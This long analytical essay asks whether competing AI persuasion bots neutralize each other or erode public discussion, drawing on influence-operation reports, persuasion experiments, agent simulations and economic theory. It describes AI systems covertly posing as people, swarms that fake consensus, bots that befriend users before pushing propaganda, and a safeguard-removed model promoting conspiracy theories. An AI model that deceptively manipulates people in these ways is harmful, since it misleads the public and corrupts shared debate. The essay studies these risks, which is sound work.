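# If everyone has persuasion bots: do they cancel out, or does shared discussion decay?

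## Persuasion bots and the two predictions about them

A persuasion bot is an AI system that converses or posts to change what people believe or do. Some bots disclose that they are AI, and others pose as ordinary people. Parties, companies and governments all have obvious uses for them, especially now that AI can beat expert human persuaders in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). People who have considered what happens when every side has these bots tend to make one of two predictions. The first is that the bots cancel out and public opinion ends up roughly where it would have been without them. The second is that public forums get worse for everyone, whichever side wins.

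DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) describes two covert networks that were active in April 2026 in the Facebook comments of the League of Filipino Students, a leftist student group. One network used fake profiles to accuse the activists of fronting for the country's communist insurgency. DFRLab, which investigates influence operations, believes with moderate confidence that this network may have ties to an army unit. The other network belonged to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation, and used the same comment sections to attack President Marcos and promote his rival, Vice President Sara Duterte. Under one of the League's posts, every comment visible in DFRLab's screenshot comes from one of the two networks. Under another activist post, one fake profile replies to another. Many of the activists' posts that month were about two university students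 whom soldiers had killed in a clash with rebels, but the Spamouflage accounts mostly responded with complaints about corruption and national leaders instead of discussing the killings.

Neither network was sophisticated. The profiles posted formulaic comments and AI-generated images. The two predictions are about what happens when the bots in such a thread can read the post, answer objections and keep up a persona for months. Both groups have *symmetric access* if they can get bots of similar ability at similar cost. *Neutralization* occurs if their efforts offset each other, so that beliefs and outcomes end up about where they would have been with no bots. The students lost a place to discuss two deaths and see what other people really thought. That place belongs to the *information commons*, which is the attention, trust and signs of real opinion that all users of a shared space draw on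 and nobody owns.

Two campaigns with opposite aims can cancel out only if they push on the same belief. The domestic network tried to lower people's opinion of the activists, and the Chinese one tried to lower their opinion of the president. Neither defended what the other attacked, so a reader who believed both would think worse of both targets. The fight over Iran in European comment sections comes closer to canceling out. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, an investigation by public broadcasters into at least 17.5 million comments on their own accounts, found supporters of the exiled opposition figure Reza Pahlavi and a network backing the Iranian government under the same posts. But the two sides were badly matched. The pro-Pahlavi side produced tens of thousands of comments, and most of the broadcasters judged that the majority of its accounts belonged to real members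 of the diaspora, with some bots amplifying them. On the government's side, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence on a single day, over 190 of them within a minute.

Symmetric access is also an assumption. The evidence for it is that the price has collapsed. An Emory University professor quoted in WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) put the cost of having a fake account send a message at "pennies", and in Georgia's 2026 race for governor suspected fake accounts attacked both candidates. Cyabra, the company that counted them, classed as many as one in four replies on X as inauthentic during some periods, but it could not tell who ran the accounts. A single operator who only wants a nastier election might well attack both candidates, so bots on both sides do not prove that two rivals are using them. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside,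 2023) lists reasons to expect unequal access. Some parties will have more money, more personal data about their targets or better AI experts, and regulation may bind only some of them. For example, a ban that companies obey could leave the strongest tools with states and criminals.

### Two contests

Arguments about whether offense or defense has the advantage here often run two contests together.

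In one kind of contest, a persuader bot tries to change a reader's belief, and a rival's counter-persuader tries to change it back or hold it in place. The persuader has the advantage if making a claim convincing takes less work than rebutting it, or if whoever speaks first keeps most of the influence gained. The counter-persuader can operate openly. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes building an AI system that writes corrections for Community Notes, the program on X in which users attach notes to misleading posts.

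The other contest is between a persuader and a filter. A filter is anything that determines whether a message reaches a reader, such as a platform's bot detector, a moderator or a reader's own habit of ignoring strangers. The persuader has the advantage if getting one more message through costs the sender less than the message is worth. The filter does better if it can stop most of the persuader's messages without too many *false positives*, meaning legitimate messages or real people that it wrongly treats as spam or bots. For example, the Pahlavi supporters posted near-identical text hundreds of times, so a filter that looks for copied comments would have silenced many real people.

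DiResta's bot has to get through both. A note appears on a post only after enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate, so her bot can't persuade anyone until its note has that agreement.

The two contests also interfere with each other. A counter-bot is a defense in the contest over belief, but it also adds to the machine-written text that reaches the filter. Suppose a thread holds 100 human comments, 55 for a proposal and 45 against, and each side then adds 200 bot comments. The count becomes 255 to 245. The same side still leads by ten, so if readers only look at which side is ahead, the bots have neutralized each other. But bots wrote four in five of the comments, and readers can no longer tell how the humans split. The totals would be the same if the humans had split 40 to 60 against the proposal and bots had added 215 comments for it and 185 against.

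So neutralization and decay can happen in the same place at the same time. A filter can also undo neutralization by itself if it catches one side's bots more often than the other's.

Moderators sometimes stop the decay with restrictions that affect everyone. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy had been covertly posting in r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, so that AI chatbots would pick up their claims. The moderators responded by banning new posts on both subjects. The sellers' rival claims might have cancelled out without the ban, but with it, people who had honest questions about peptides had to ask them elsewhere.

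### The optimistic case

A blogger argued against alarm about persuasion bots in a 2023 essay. The argument begins with *exposure*, which means that a person sees a message or has the conversation, whether or not it persuades them. A single prolific writer against COVID vaccines already produces more than most people will ever read. Media coverage and people's reading habits limit his influence, and a million imitators would change neither. Versions tailored to liberals, parents, or the elderly would help somewhat, but human writers already supply a range of these, and the benefit of adding more falls quickly.

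That answers the worry about bots that only publish. The essay takes more seriously bots that appear in people's replies and private messages as friendly strangers and, worse, bots that spend months as someone's online friend before introducing propaganda. The essay then gives several arguments against these.

People already screen out strangers. A well-known blogger gets a stream of mediocre arguers who fake friendship to win support for something, and so engages mainly with people who come through acquaintances or have some kind of social proof. Ordinary users have sorted themselves into village-like communities with their own jargon and standards. Technical barriers come next, such as puzzles that block automated sign-ups, checks that an account belongs to a human, or a fee per account, which is trivial for one person but expensive for someone running thousands. The author argues that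 once bots threaten to drive users away, platforms will have strong reasons to adopt harsh measures and users will put up with them, though the author doesn't insist that any particular barrier will work. The author worries more about the resulting loss of privacy.

The essay also expects a backlash. Someone who discovers that a friend of a year was a soft-drink company's chatbot will never buy the drink again, and companies can foresee this. The essay then argues that the side with more people and the support of governments and technology companies will probably get the better bots, so the danger is that bots will entrench established opinion and drown out dissent. Most bots will in any case be selling cryptocurrency scams, because people rarely change their minds on the big political questions, and these scam bots will use up the limited room people have for online friends. The essay concedes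 one real loss, that people will grow warier of strangers and miss some friendships. It ends by suggesting that any bot good enough to befriend might be good company, and that duller ones do little harm.

A reader could accept the whole essay and still doubt that opposing bots cancel out, because hardly any of its arguments support that claim. The screening arguments are about bots trying to get past filters, and they imply that most bots will never be heard. The one argument about rival persuaders implies a lopsided result.

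The essay's prediction that chatbots would stay well behind a skilled human propagandist for many years has already proved wrong, but the exposure argument never depended on it. The argument from social screening has a bigger gap. Screening protects people in close-knit communities, but not in the open comments under a student group's public post or a broadcaster's news item. The essay partly acknowledges this when it notes that some people do answer bad-faith strangers on Twitter. Its forecasts for 2030 have the same gap. It gives 95 percent odds that fewer than one in ten of the blog's readers will have unknowingly had a chatbot as a good friend for over a month, or strongly suspect they did. It gives 85 percent odds that the median reader will estimate that 5 percent or less of the accounts they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots. Both forecasts could come true even if bots filled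 every open comment section.

### The pessimistic case

In *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse*, the security technologist Schneier (2020) predicted that software that could write passable text would soon merge with social media bots that already had names, photographs and biographies. A Harvard student, Max Weiss, had recently used a text generator to write 1,000 distinct comments on a Medicaid proposal, and the officials in charge accepted them as genuine until he told them otherwise. Schneier expected foreign states, domestic groups and candidates to run such personas, making political debate "mostly bots arguing with other bots".

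He expected bots to drown out the debate rather than swing it. The best analyses he knew of found that bots had not affected the 2016 US presidential election, and he allowed that artificial personas might never tilt opinion. The pessimist, then, more or less accepts that the bots will cancel out, but thinks they will harm discussion anyway.

Something like what he pictured has since happened, though in an unexpected form. Alethea's *How the Epstein files blew up a pro-Trump AI bot network* describes at least 400 fake profiles on X that began contradicting and arguing with one another when the partisan sources they copied from fell out over the files. Alethea sells the software that found them. The bots all belonged to a single campaign, so the case isn't evidence of how rival campaigns' bots would interact, but it does show that bots can argue with each other without anyone planning it.

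Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that magazines, courts and legislatures had relied on the effort of writing to limit the number of submissions. When AI removes that effort, the recipients cannot keep up, even if each submission is harmless. But AI also gives speechwriting help to citizens who could never afford a speechwriter, and Schneier and Sanders would not give up that benefit to eliminate the fraud. They expect defensive AI to help but never to win outright.

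*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the pessimistic case. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. It stresses the harm of false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what their peers seem to think, and a crowd's combined judgment is useful only if its members judge independently. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, describes this as one operator speaking through thousands of masks. According to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, trust then falls, people retreat into private groups, attention shifts to celebrities and verified accounts, and real users are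 accused of being bots.

Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why well-meaning swarms couldn't just counter malicious ones. Platforms tend to reward outrage and fear, which manipulators readily supply, and honest groups will not impersonate or deceive people. These reasons apply when an honest side faces a dishonest one. They are much weaker when both sides cheat, as both did under the Filipino students' posts, and the swarm argument then has to rest on damage to shared discussion. Schroeder and colleagues think defenders could cause that damage too, because counter-bots that flood a platform could drown out the people they were meant to protect.

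Much of this is projection, and the paper calls its pathways of harm conditional. Its best historical case helps the optimists. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, as the exposure argument would predict. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff limited how fast that operation could work and learn, and that AI removes this limit. Newer support comes from simulation. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that AI agents coordinated propaganda without human direction, though this doesn't show that such agents could win the attention of real people.

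The two camps disagree most about what platforms will do. The 2023 essay predicts that platforms will act firmly against bots because bots drive users away. Schroeder and colleagues agree that mass departures would force platforms to act, but they note that fake accounts also inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, so they expect platforms to settle for a tolerable level of fakery.

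### Email as the precedent

The history of spam is the natural place to look for evidence about contests between persuaders and filters. Anyone could email everyone at almost no cost, senders kept any profit while recipients and mail providers bore the nuisance, and filters had to stop the flood without losing real messages. Spam offers less evidence about contests between rival persuaders, because spammers mostly wanted a sale and had little reason to rebut each other. The main difference from a forum is that an inbox is private. A spam message that gets through bothers one person, who can delete it, and it isn't evidence of what the neighbours think. A fake comment on a forum is visible to every later reader and passes for evidence of other people's opinions, and when a moderator removes a real comment by mistake, everybody loses it. Fake votes, too, are useful only where they can influence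 other people. Reddit now removes nearly two million of them a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

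## When opposing persuasion cancels out

Rival persuasion bots cancel out only if four conditions hold. Both sides must have bots of comparable ability, both must use them, the bots must reach the same people at about the same time, and their effects on each person must offset each other.

### Comparable bots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the best measure of what a side loses by relying on human persuaders. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted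 with an AI about a non-political topic.

Among the human persuaders were 56 elite debaters. Every one of them had got to the semifinals or further in a leading international contest, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another group had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives results in points on the 0–100 scale, with each group's own effect measured against the control group.

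| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters spent eight hours using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that chance could explain it. In the fourth experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by about three times as much as the canvassers did.

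The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the 13 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

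Most of what AI adds is volume, and how much a side loses without it probably depends on the setting. In a private chat, a bot can send 300 words at a time. Posts in a comment section are short and replies may come hours apart, so a human volunteer should do about as well per exchange there, although bots can join far more threads.

This also suggests that a campaign doesn't need the best model. Models whose weights anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by months, but an older model can also produce 300 words in a second. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, a campaign video raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3 on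 average. The strongest model on this issue, Claude Sonnet 4, raised it by 22.4 points, and the weakest, Grok 4, by 18.8. A campaign with the weakest model would trail a rival with the strongest by less than four points, and would still do better than the video.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues told some of the bots to persuade by giving a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. This slightly helped Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Two campaigns using the same model could therefore end up with unequally persuasive bots because one wrote a worse prompt.

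Training can narrow the gap in persuasiveness between small and large models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, by rewarding it whenever a listener's stance moved in the desired direction. It became about as persuasive as much larger models. The listeners in the training were also AI models, so it is less clear how well the small model would persuade people.

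Opposing sides are much less equal in their control over models than in their access to them. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, if both sides rent the most capable systems, the suppliers could tilt the contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Models already decline to argue for some positions. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write messages for both sides of several disputes. When they assigned it to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, 97 percent of its messages argued the opposite. Few people would object to that, but a supplier could do the same on a question where reasonable people disagree, and the side it refused would have to make do with whatever open model it could get.

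A platform's owner has other advantages because it decides which posts people see, knows what they have read, and can exempt its own accounts from its bot filter. The owner of a popular AI assistant already has an audience. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a secretly slanted assistant hardly changed its users' views, largely because the subject it was slanted on seldom came up.

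Two well-funded campaigns in a country with several competing AI suppliers will probably have similar bots. This is less likely when one side owns the forum or when a government controls what the models may output. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes the related prediction that AI will most help actors who previously could not produce much, and that state control over AI development could build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology.

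### Who pays for the other side

A side can have access to a good bot without anyone bothering to run it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, even if the large group has more to lose in total.

Suppose a new rule would bring ten firms £10 million each and cost 50 million consumers £3 each. The firms would gain £100 million in total, and the consumers would lose £150 million. Suppose also that a £1 million bot campaign raises the chance that the rule passes by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth £2 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. A counter-campaign that reversed the increase would be worth only 60p to each consumer. If it also cost £1 million,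 about 1.7 million consumers would have to contribute their 60p to fund it, and each of them would do better to let the others pay.

Cheaper bots make it easier to answer a campaign. If the counter-campaign costs £1,000 instead of £1 million, a small consumer group or even one person can afford it. Hackenburg and colleagues think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But producing the text is only part of the work. Somebody has to notice the campaign, care enough to answer it and keep answering for as long as the other side continues. And if the campaign is covert, its opponents may not know it exists.

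The peptide sellers in r/biohackers, for example, had a financial motive to promote peptides. Nobody makes a living by telling people that peptides are unproven, so the main organized opposition came from the forum's unpaid moderators.

Bots seem most likely to cancel out where both sides already had paid persuaders before bots existed. An election between two large parties is a better candidate than drug marketing, product reviews or obscure regulations, because each party has a great deal to lose by staying out. Where only one side used to pay for persuasion, cheap bots may simply let it do more.

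### The same people at the same time

An elite debater moves a person 8.3 points, and an AI moves a person 12.9. If the effects of separate conversations simply add up, someone who hears the AI argue for a proposal and the debater argue against it ends up 4.6 points more favorable. On the same assumption, the net effect is zero if both sides use equally good AIs.

That zero depends on who talks to whom. Suppose half the public leans toward a proposal, half leans against it, and everyone talks only to the bot they already agree with. Supporters move up 12.9 points and opponents move down 12.9 points. Average opinion stays the same, but the two camps are now 25.8 points further apart. The vote might come out as it would have without the bots, so someone who looked only at the result would conclude that the bots had canceled out.

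The average doesn't stay at zero if the camps differ in size. With 60 percent of people in one camp and 40 percent in the other, it moves by 0.6 × 12.9 − 0.4 × 12.9, or about 2.6 points, toward the larger camp. More generally, if one side's bot reaches a share *p* of the public and the other's reaches a share *q*, the average moves by 12.9 × (*p* − *q*), so it stays the same only if the two bots have equal reach. Keeping each person's views from moving also requires the bots to reach the same people, which is much harder to arrange.

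These figures are too high for people who already agree with the bot, since someone at 95 on a 100-point scale can't move up by 12.9 points. They also depend on everyone talking to a bot, and most people may not. The pattern of exposure is still a good reason to doubt that everyone will hear both sides. According to *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure than to change them, and most people will keep seeing little political news.

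Researchers who study persuasion bots rely on opposing persuasion to cancel out on average in their own experiments. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments that randomly assigned which side the bot argued, so that the research would not push opinion one way overall, though many participants did change their minds.

Time raises a similar problem, because the effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among people who had talked to an AI, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. (The starting figure matches the one above by coincidence.) Suppose one party's bot talks to a voter in January and the other party's bot talks to the same voter the day before a November election. By polling day,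 the effect of the January conversation is about 1.9 points and that of the recent one is 12.9, which leaves the voter 11 points closer to the party whose bot spoke last.

The difference would still be large if the gap were shorter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study also led by Hackenburg, found that 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after one month. If the same held here, the bot that came a month later would finish roughly 8 points ahead.

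Experiments with human-written messages suggest the same thing. In a 2010 study, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people the same mix of opposing messages either together or spread over days or weeks. When the messages were spread out, the most recent one had more influence on most people, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. But people who thought carefully about each message as it arrived tended to keep the view they formed first.

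Campaign advertising shows both patterns outside the laboratory. In the 2006 Texas governor's race, Alan Gerber and colleagues got the incumbent's campaign to randomize where and when it ran about $2 million of television and radio ads. The television ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon disappeared. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighboring counties that saw different numbers of presidential campaign ads because they belonged to different television markets. They found that the total amount of advertising made almost no difference to turnout, but that a candidate who out-advertised the opponent gained votes. That is roughly what one would expect if rival ads offset each other. The result may not apply to bots in private chats, though, because they lack the shared audience of television, where supporters of both candidates watch many of the same programs.

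If the last message counts most, both campaigns should save their money for the final week. Their messages would then arrive together and offset each other. Nasim and Fay tested this in a simulation of 30 AI agents with different personas. In every round, each agent read the posts of four others and rewrote its own opinion. Two campaigns argued over whether economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions. Each campaign could send 250 messages over 25 rounds, concentrated early, concentrated late or spread evenly. Nasim and Fay scored the outcome on a scale from −1 to 1 and compared it with runs of the same population without campaigns.

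The side arguing for the claim finished 0.06 ahead of where opinion would have been anyway when both campaigns spent early, 0.03 ahead when both spent late, and 0.15 ahead when it spent early and its opponent spent late. That side always did best by choosing a different schedule from its opponent's, while the opponent mostly did best by choosing the same one, so whatever the pair of schedules, at least one side would have done better by switching. When Nasim and Fay replaced the AI agents with a simple numerical model of opinion, both sides settled on spending late, as the reasoning about the final week predicts.

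On the main topic, the difference between overlapping and separate schedules was small enough that it might be due to chance, though the same pattern appeared with a second topic and in a more segregated network. A more serious problem is that the simulated effects didn't fade. The agents kept exchanging opinions for eight rounds after the campaigns ended, and opinion didn't drift back on any of the eight topics tested. People do forget, so the early campaign's advantage in this simulation may well go to the late campaign in real life. The result that seems most likely to carry over is that a campaign gains by speaking when nobody is answering it.

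Both sides in an election know the deadline, but most arguments in a forum have none, and a rumor can do its damage in an afternoon. Even in elections, rivals may prefer to act at different times. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two elites who expect to alternate in power and can both reshape public opinion cheaply. A highly polarized public, split almost evenly, is attractive to the elite in power because a small push wins a majority, but the rival can win it back just as easily when power changes hands. Cheaper persuasion can either raise or lower polarization in this model, depending on which consideration is stronger, and neither elite is trying to leave opinion where it would have been without persuasion.

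### Two bots and one reader

Even when both bots reach the same person in the same week, their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects, because people compare arguments. A weak argument can look fine until someone sees a better one.

A frame presents an issue by emphasizing one consideration over others, such as free speech or public safety when a hate group wants to hold a rally. Chong and Druckman showed in 2007 that strong frames beat weak ones when people heard both, but had no such advantage when people heard only one. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports the same pattern when AI systems pass political content to one another. On a scale of how much of the content survived, a weak pro-development frame fell from 0.34 alone to 0.14 with a competing frame, while a strong free-speech frame rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

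If people respond to bots in the same way, two equally capable bots won't cancel out when one side has a stronger argument. The side with the weaker argument would do better where nobody replies, and might reasonably avoid the debate. A strong argument here means one that people find convincing, whether or not it is true.

The order of the arguments matters too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion in front of an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the one that spoke second won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. It could read its opponent's latest argument before writing its own, and its opponent could not answer its final statement. It is unclear whether human readers would give the last speaker as large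 an advantage as the AI judge did.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found the reverse in *When Order Matters*. When one strong model and two weaker ones answered multiple-choice questions as a group, the strong model had much more influence on the group's answer if it spoke first. But this group had no outside judge. The models were persuading one another, and whichever spoke first shaped what the rest wrote, whereas Carro's judge only had to choose a winner at the end.

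In a forum, someone who reads a finished thread is in the judge's position and may be swayed by whoever replied last, while someone who joins early is in the position of the weaker models. Forums also don't make anyone stop after three turns. If having the last word helps, two bots can keep replying to each other for as long as the thread stays open, and neither will keep the advantage for long.

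Some experiments have shown the same people opposing AI arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds while the participant asked questions. In others, a single copy argued one side, which was the correct one half the time.

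Among participants with mainstream views, 38 percent changed their answer after hearing from one AI and 24 percent after hearing from two. Among the skeptics, the figures were 35 and 28 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. So a second AI arguing the other side seems to make people somewhat less likely to change their answers. But about a quarter of the answers still changed, more of them toward the right answer than away from it. Rahman and colleagues compared only these two formats, so it is hard to tell how many people would have changed their answers just by thinking about the question again.

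*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to an attack by one bot followed by a reply from another. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some then talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued for it, and their belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a later conversation, an AI rebutted the false claims they had heard, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started.

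In a separate group, an AI that argued against the theory from the start lowered belief by 12.1 points. If the two effects had simply added up, people who heard both sides would have ended 1.5 points above their starting point, but they ended below it. The correcting AI may have had more effect because it came second and could respond to specific claims, and because belief had further to fall by then. The most important possible reason is that the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them. No rival campaign will have that advantage. In an ordinary dispute, each side would accuse the other of lying, and the reader would have to decide whom to believe.

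Costello and colleagues got a similar result with standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction. So it is fairly clear that a later conversation can undo an earlier one. It is less clear whether it would do so without the announcement, and the first persuader might then try again.

Other experiments address parts of the question. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with another person. Those whose chatbot consistently opposed them changed their opinions more than those with other kinds of chatbot, although they trusted it less. In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), audiences watched three AI agents with conflicting philosophies debate technology policy live for 25 minutes, and filled in questionnaires before and after. This design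 can measure the effect of the whole debate on people, but not whether one agent reversed another's effect.

No experiment appears to have tested neutralization directly. Such an experiment would have people talk separately with two rival persuasion bots about a political question, vary the order of the conversations and the time between them, and compare these people with others who talked to no bot. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaders one at a time, so the net effect of zero for AI against AI is a calculation that nobody has yet tested on people.

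The simulation by Nasim and Fay, which used AI agents in place of people, included all the necessary comparisons. On three contested claims, the opposing campaigns moved opinion in opposite directions when they ran alone. When they ran together, average opinion landed in between or close to where it would have been with no campaign. This is the best evidence for neutralization so far. But the campaigns also made the agents' opinions more alike, whichever way the average moved. The size of this effect may not mean much, because the agents lost between 29 and 45 percent of the variance in their opinions even without a campaign, and AI agents are known to converge more than people do. Still, the simulation shows that two campaigns can leave average opinion roughly unchanged while changing the range of views.

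### What theory says about competing persuaders

Economists have studied competing persuaders for decades, and some have found conditions under which competition leaves the audience better informed than before, a better outcome than cancelling out.

In a 1986 paper, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered interested parties who can hide facts but can't make them up. A single seller can mislead a decision-maker who doesn't think to ask what the seller is leaving out. This fails when two parties have opposed interests, because each wants to reveal the facts that the other wants to hide. This result requires both sides to have the relevant evidence and the audience to be able to verify it. Persuasion bots can invent evidence, and people reading a comment section rarely check it.

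In Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's 2017 model, each sender commits in advance to a way of producing information, such as a particular test or study, and must report whatever comes out. They found that competition can't make the audience less informed as long as each sender can, on its own, add any amount of information to what the others provide. A campaign can no longer do that if the AI model's supplier refuses its bot or a platform's filter blocks the bot's messages.

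*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of theory to AI models whose makers' aims all differ from the user's. In its example, a doctor consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model aims to improve the patient's health but also gets a bonus *b* if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. With *k* companies and one prescription per patient, the average of the models' aims is the patient's health plus *b*/*k*. Since *b*/*k* is the same whichever drug the doctor picks, the biases cancel out in the average.

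Collina and colleagues prove that competition among biased models serves a user about as well as a perfectly aligned model would, provided that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's own and that a perfectly aligned model could have led her to the best choice. This result assumes that the user knows how each model behaves in conversation, talks to all of them and updates her beliefs correctly. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a user who tests each model in advance and then deals only with the best one.

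Political bots may not meet the condition about aims. Suppose one party's bot is designed only to win a vote for its candidate, and the other's only to win a vote for the opponent. No weighted average of these aims depends on which candidate would govern better, which is what the voter wants to know. The drug companies' models avoid this problem because each gives at least a little weight to the patient's welfare.

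Ravindran and Cui have a separate result for purely opposed senders, which Collina and colleagues discuss. Competition forces these senders to reveal everything, but in an ordinary decision this holds only if the audience has a different best choice for every possible state of the world. In a two-candidate election, a voter has only two choices but there are a great many possible states of the world, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

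## Whether true claims have an advantage

If a bot defending a true claim and a bot defending a false one cancel each other out, readers end up no better informed. They would benefit from the exchange only if true claims were easier to defend.

In the usual terms, which come from Scott Alexander's essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a *symmetric weapon* works equally well for truth and falsehood, and an *asymmetric weapon* works better for the side that is right. Alexander counts violence, rhetoric and documentaries as symmetric. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If the side that is right wins because it has the better filmmakers, it wins "by coincidence". Logical debate is Alexander's example of an asymmetric weapon, because under ideal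 conditions the side that is right can present stronger evidence.

Suppose a conversation with either side's bot moves a person 10 points toward that side. Someone who talks to both ends up where they started, however many bots there are. Now suppose the bot defending the truth moves people 12 points and its rival moves them 8. Everyone who talks to both moves 4 points toward the truth, so giving both sides more bots helps the public. But the side that is wrong can still break even by reaching one and a half times as many people. If bots do persuade better when they defend the truth, equal access matters because it stops a richer side that is wrong from offsetting that advantage by reaching more people.

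### Facts and things that look like facts

The best evidence that AI persuasion might favor true claims comes from research on why it works. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 talk to 1,290 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. On average, participants began about 82 percent sure that their theory was true. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

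| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| The AI argues with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| It tries to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| It keeps its replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know beforehand that it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate with it | 11.9 |
| It tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

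Only the last version did clearly worse. Without evidence, the AI turned to analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. This had only about a third as much effect. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. A forum reply could therefore have most of the effect of a conversation, although in the experiment the AI wrote each single message to answer reasons the reader had just given.

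So people respond to evidence much more than to charm. But this favors the truth only if the side that is wrong can't produce equally convincing evidence. *Just the Facts* doesn't test this, because the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed could raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories by amounts so close that the difference could be due to chance. The same was true of the standard model, which raised belief by 11.9 and lowered it by 12.9. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so the AI arguing against them was nearly always arguing for the truth.

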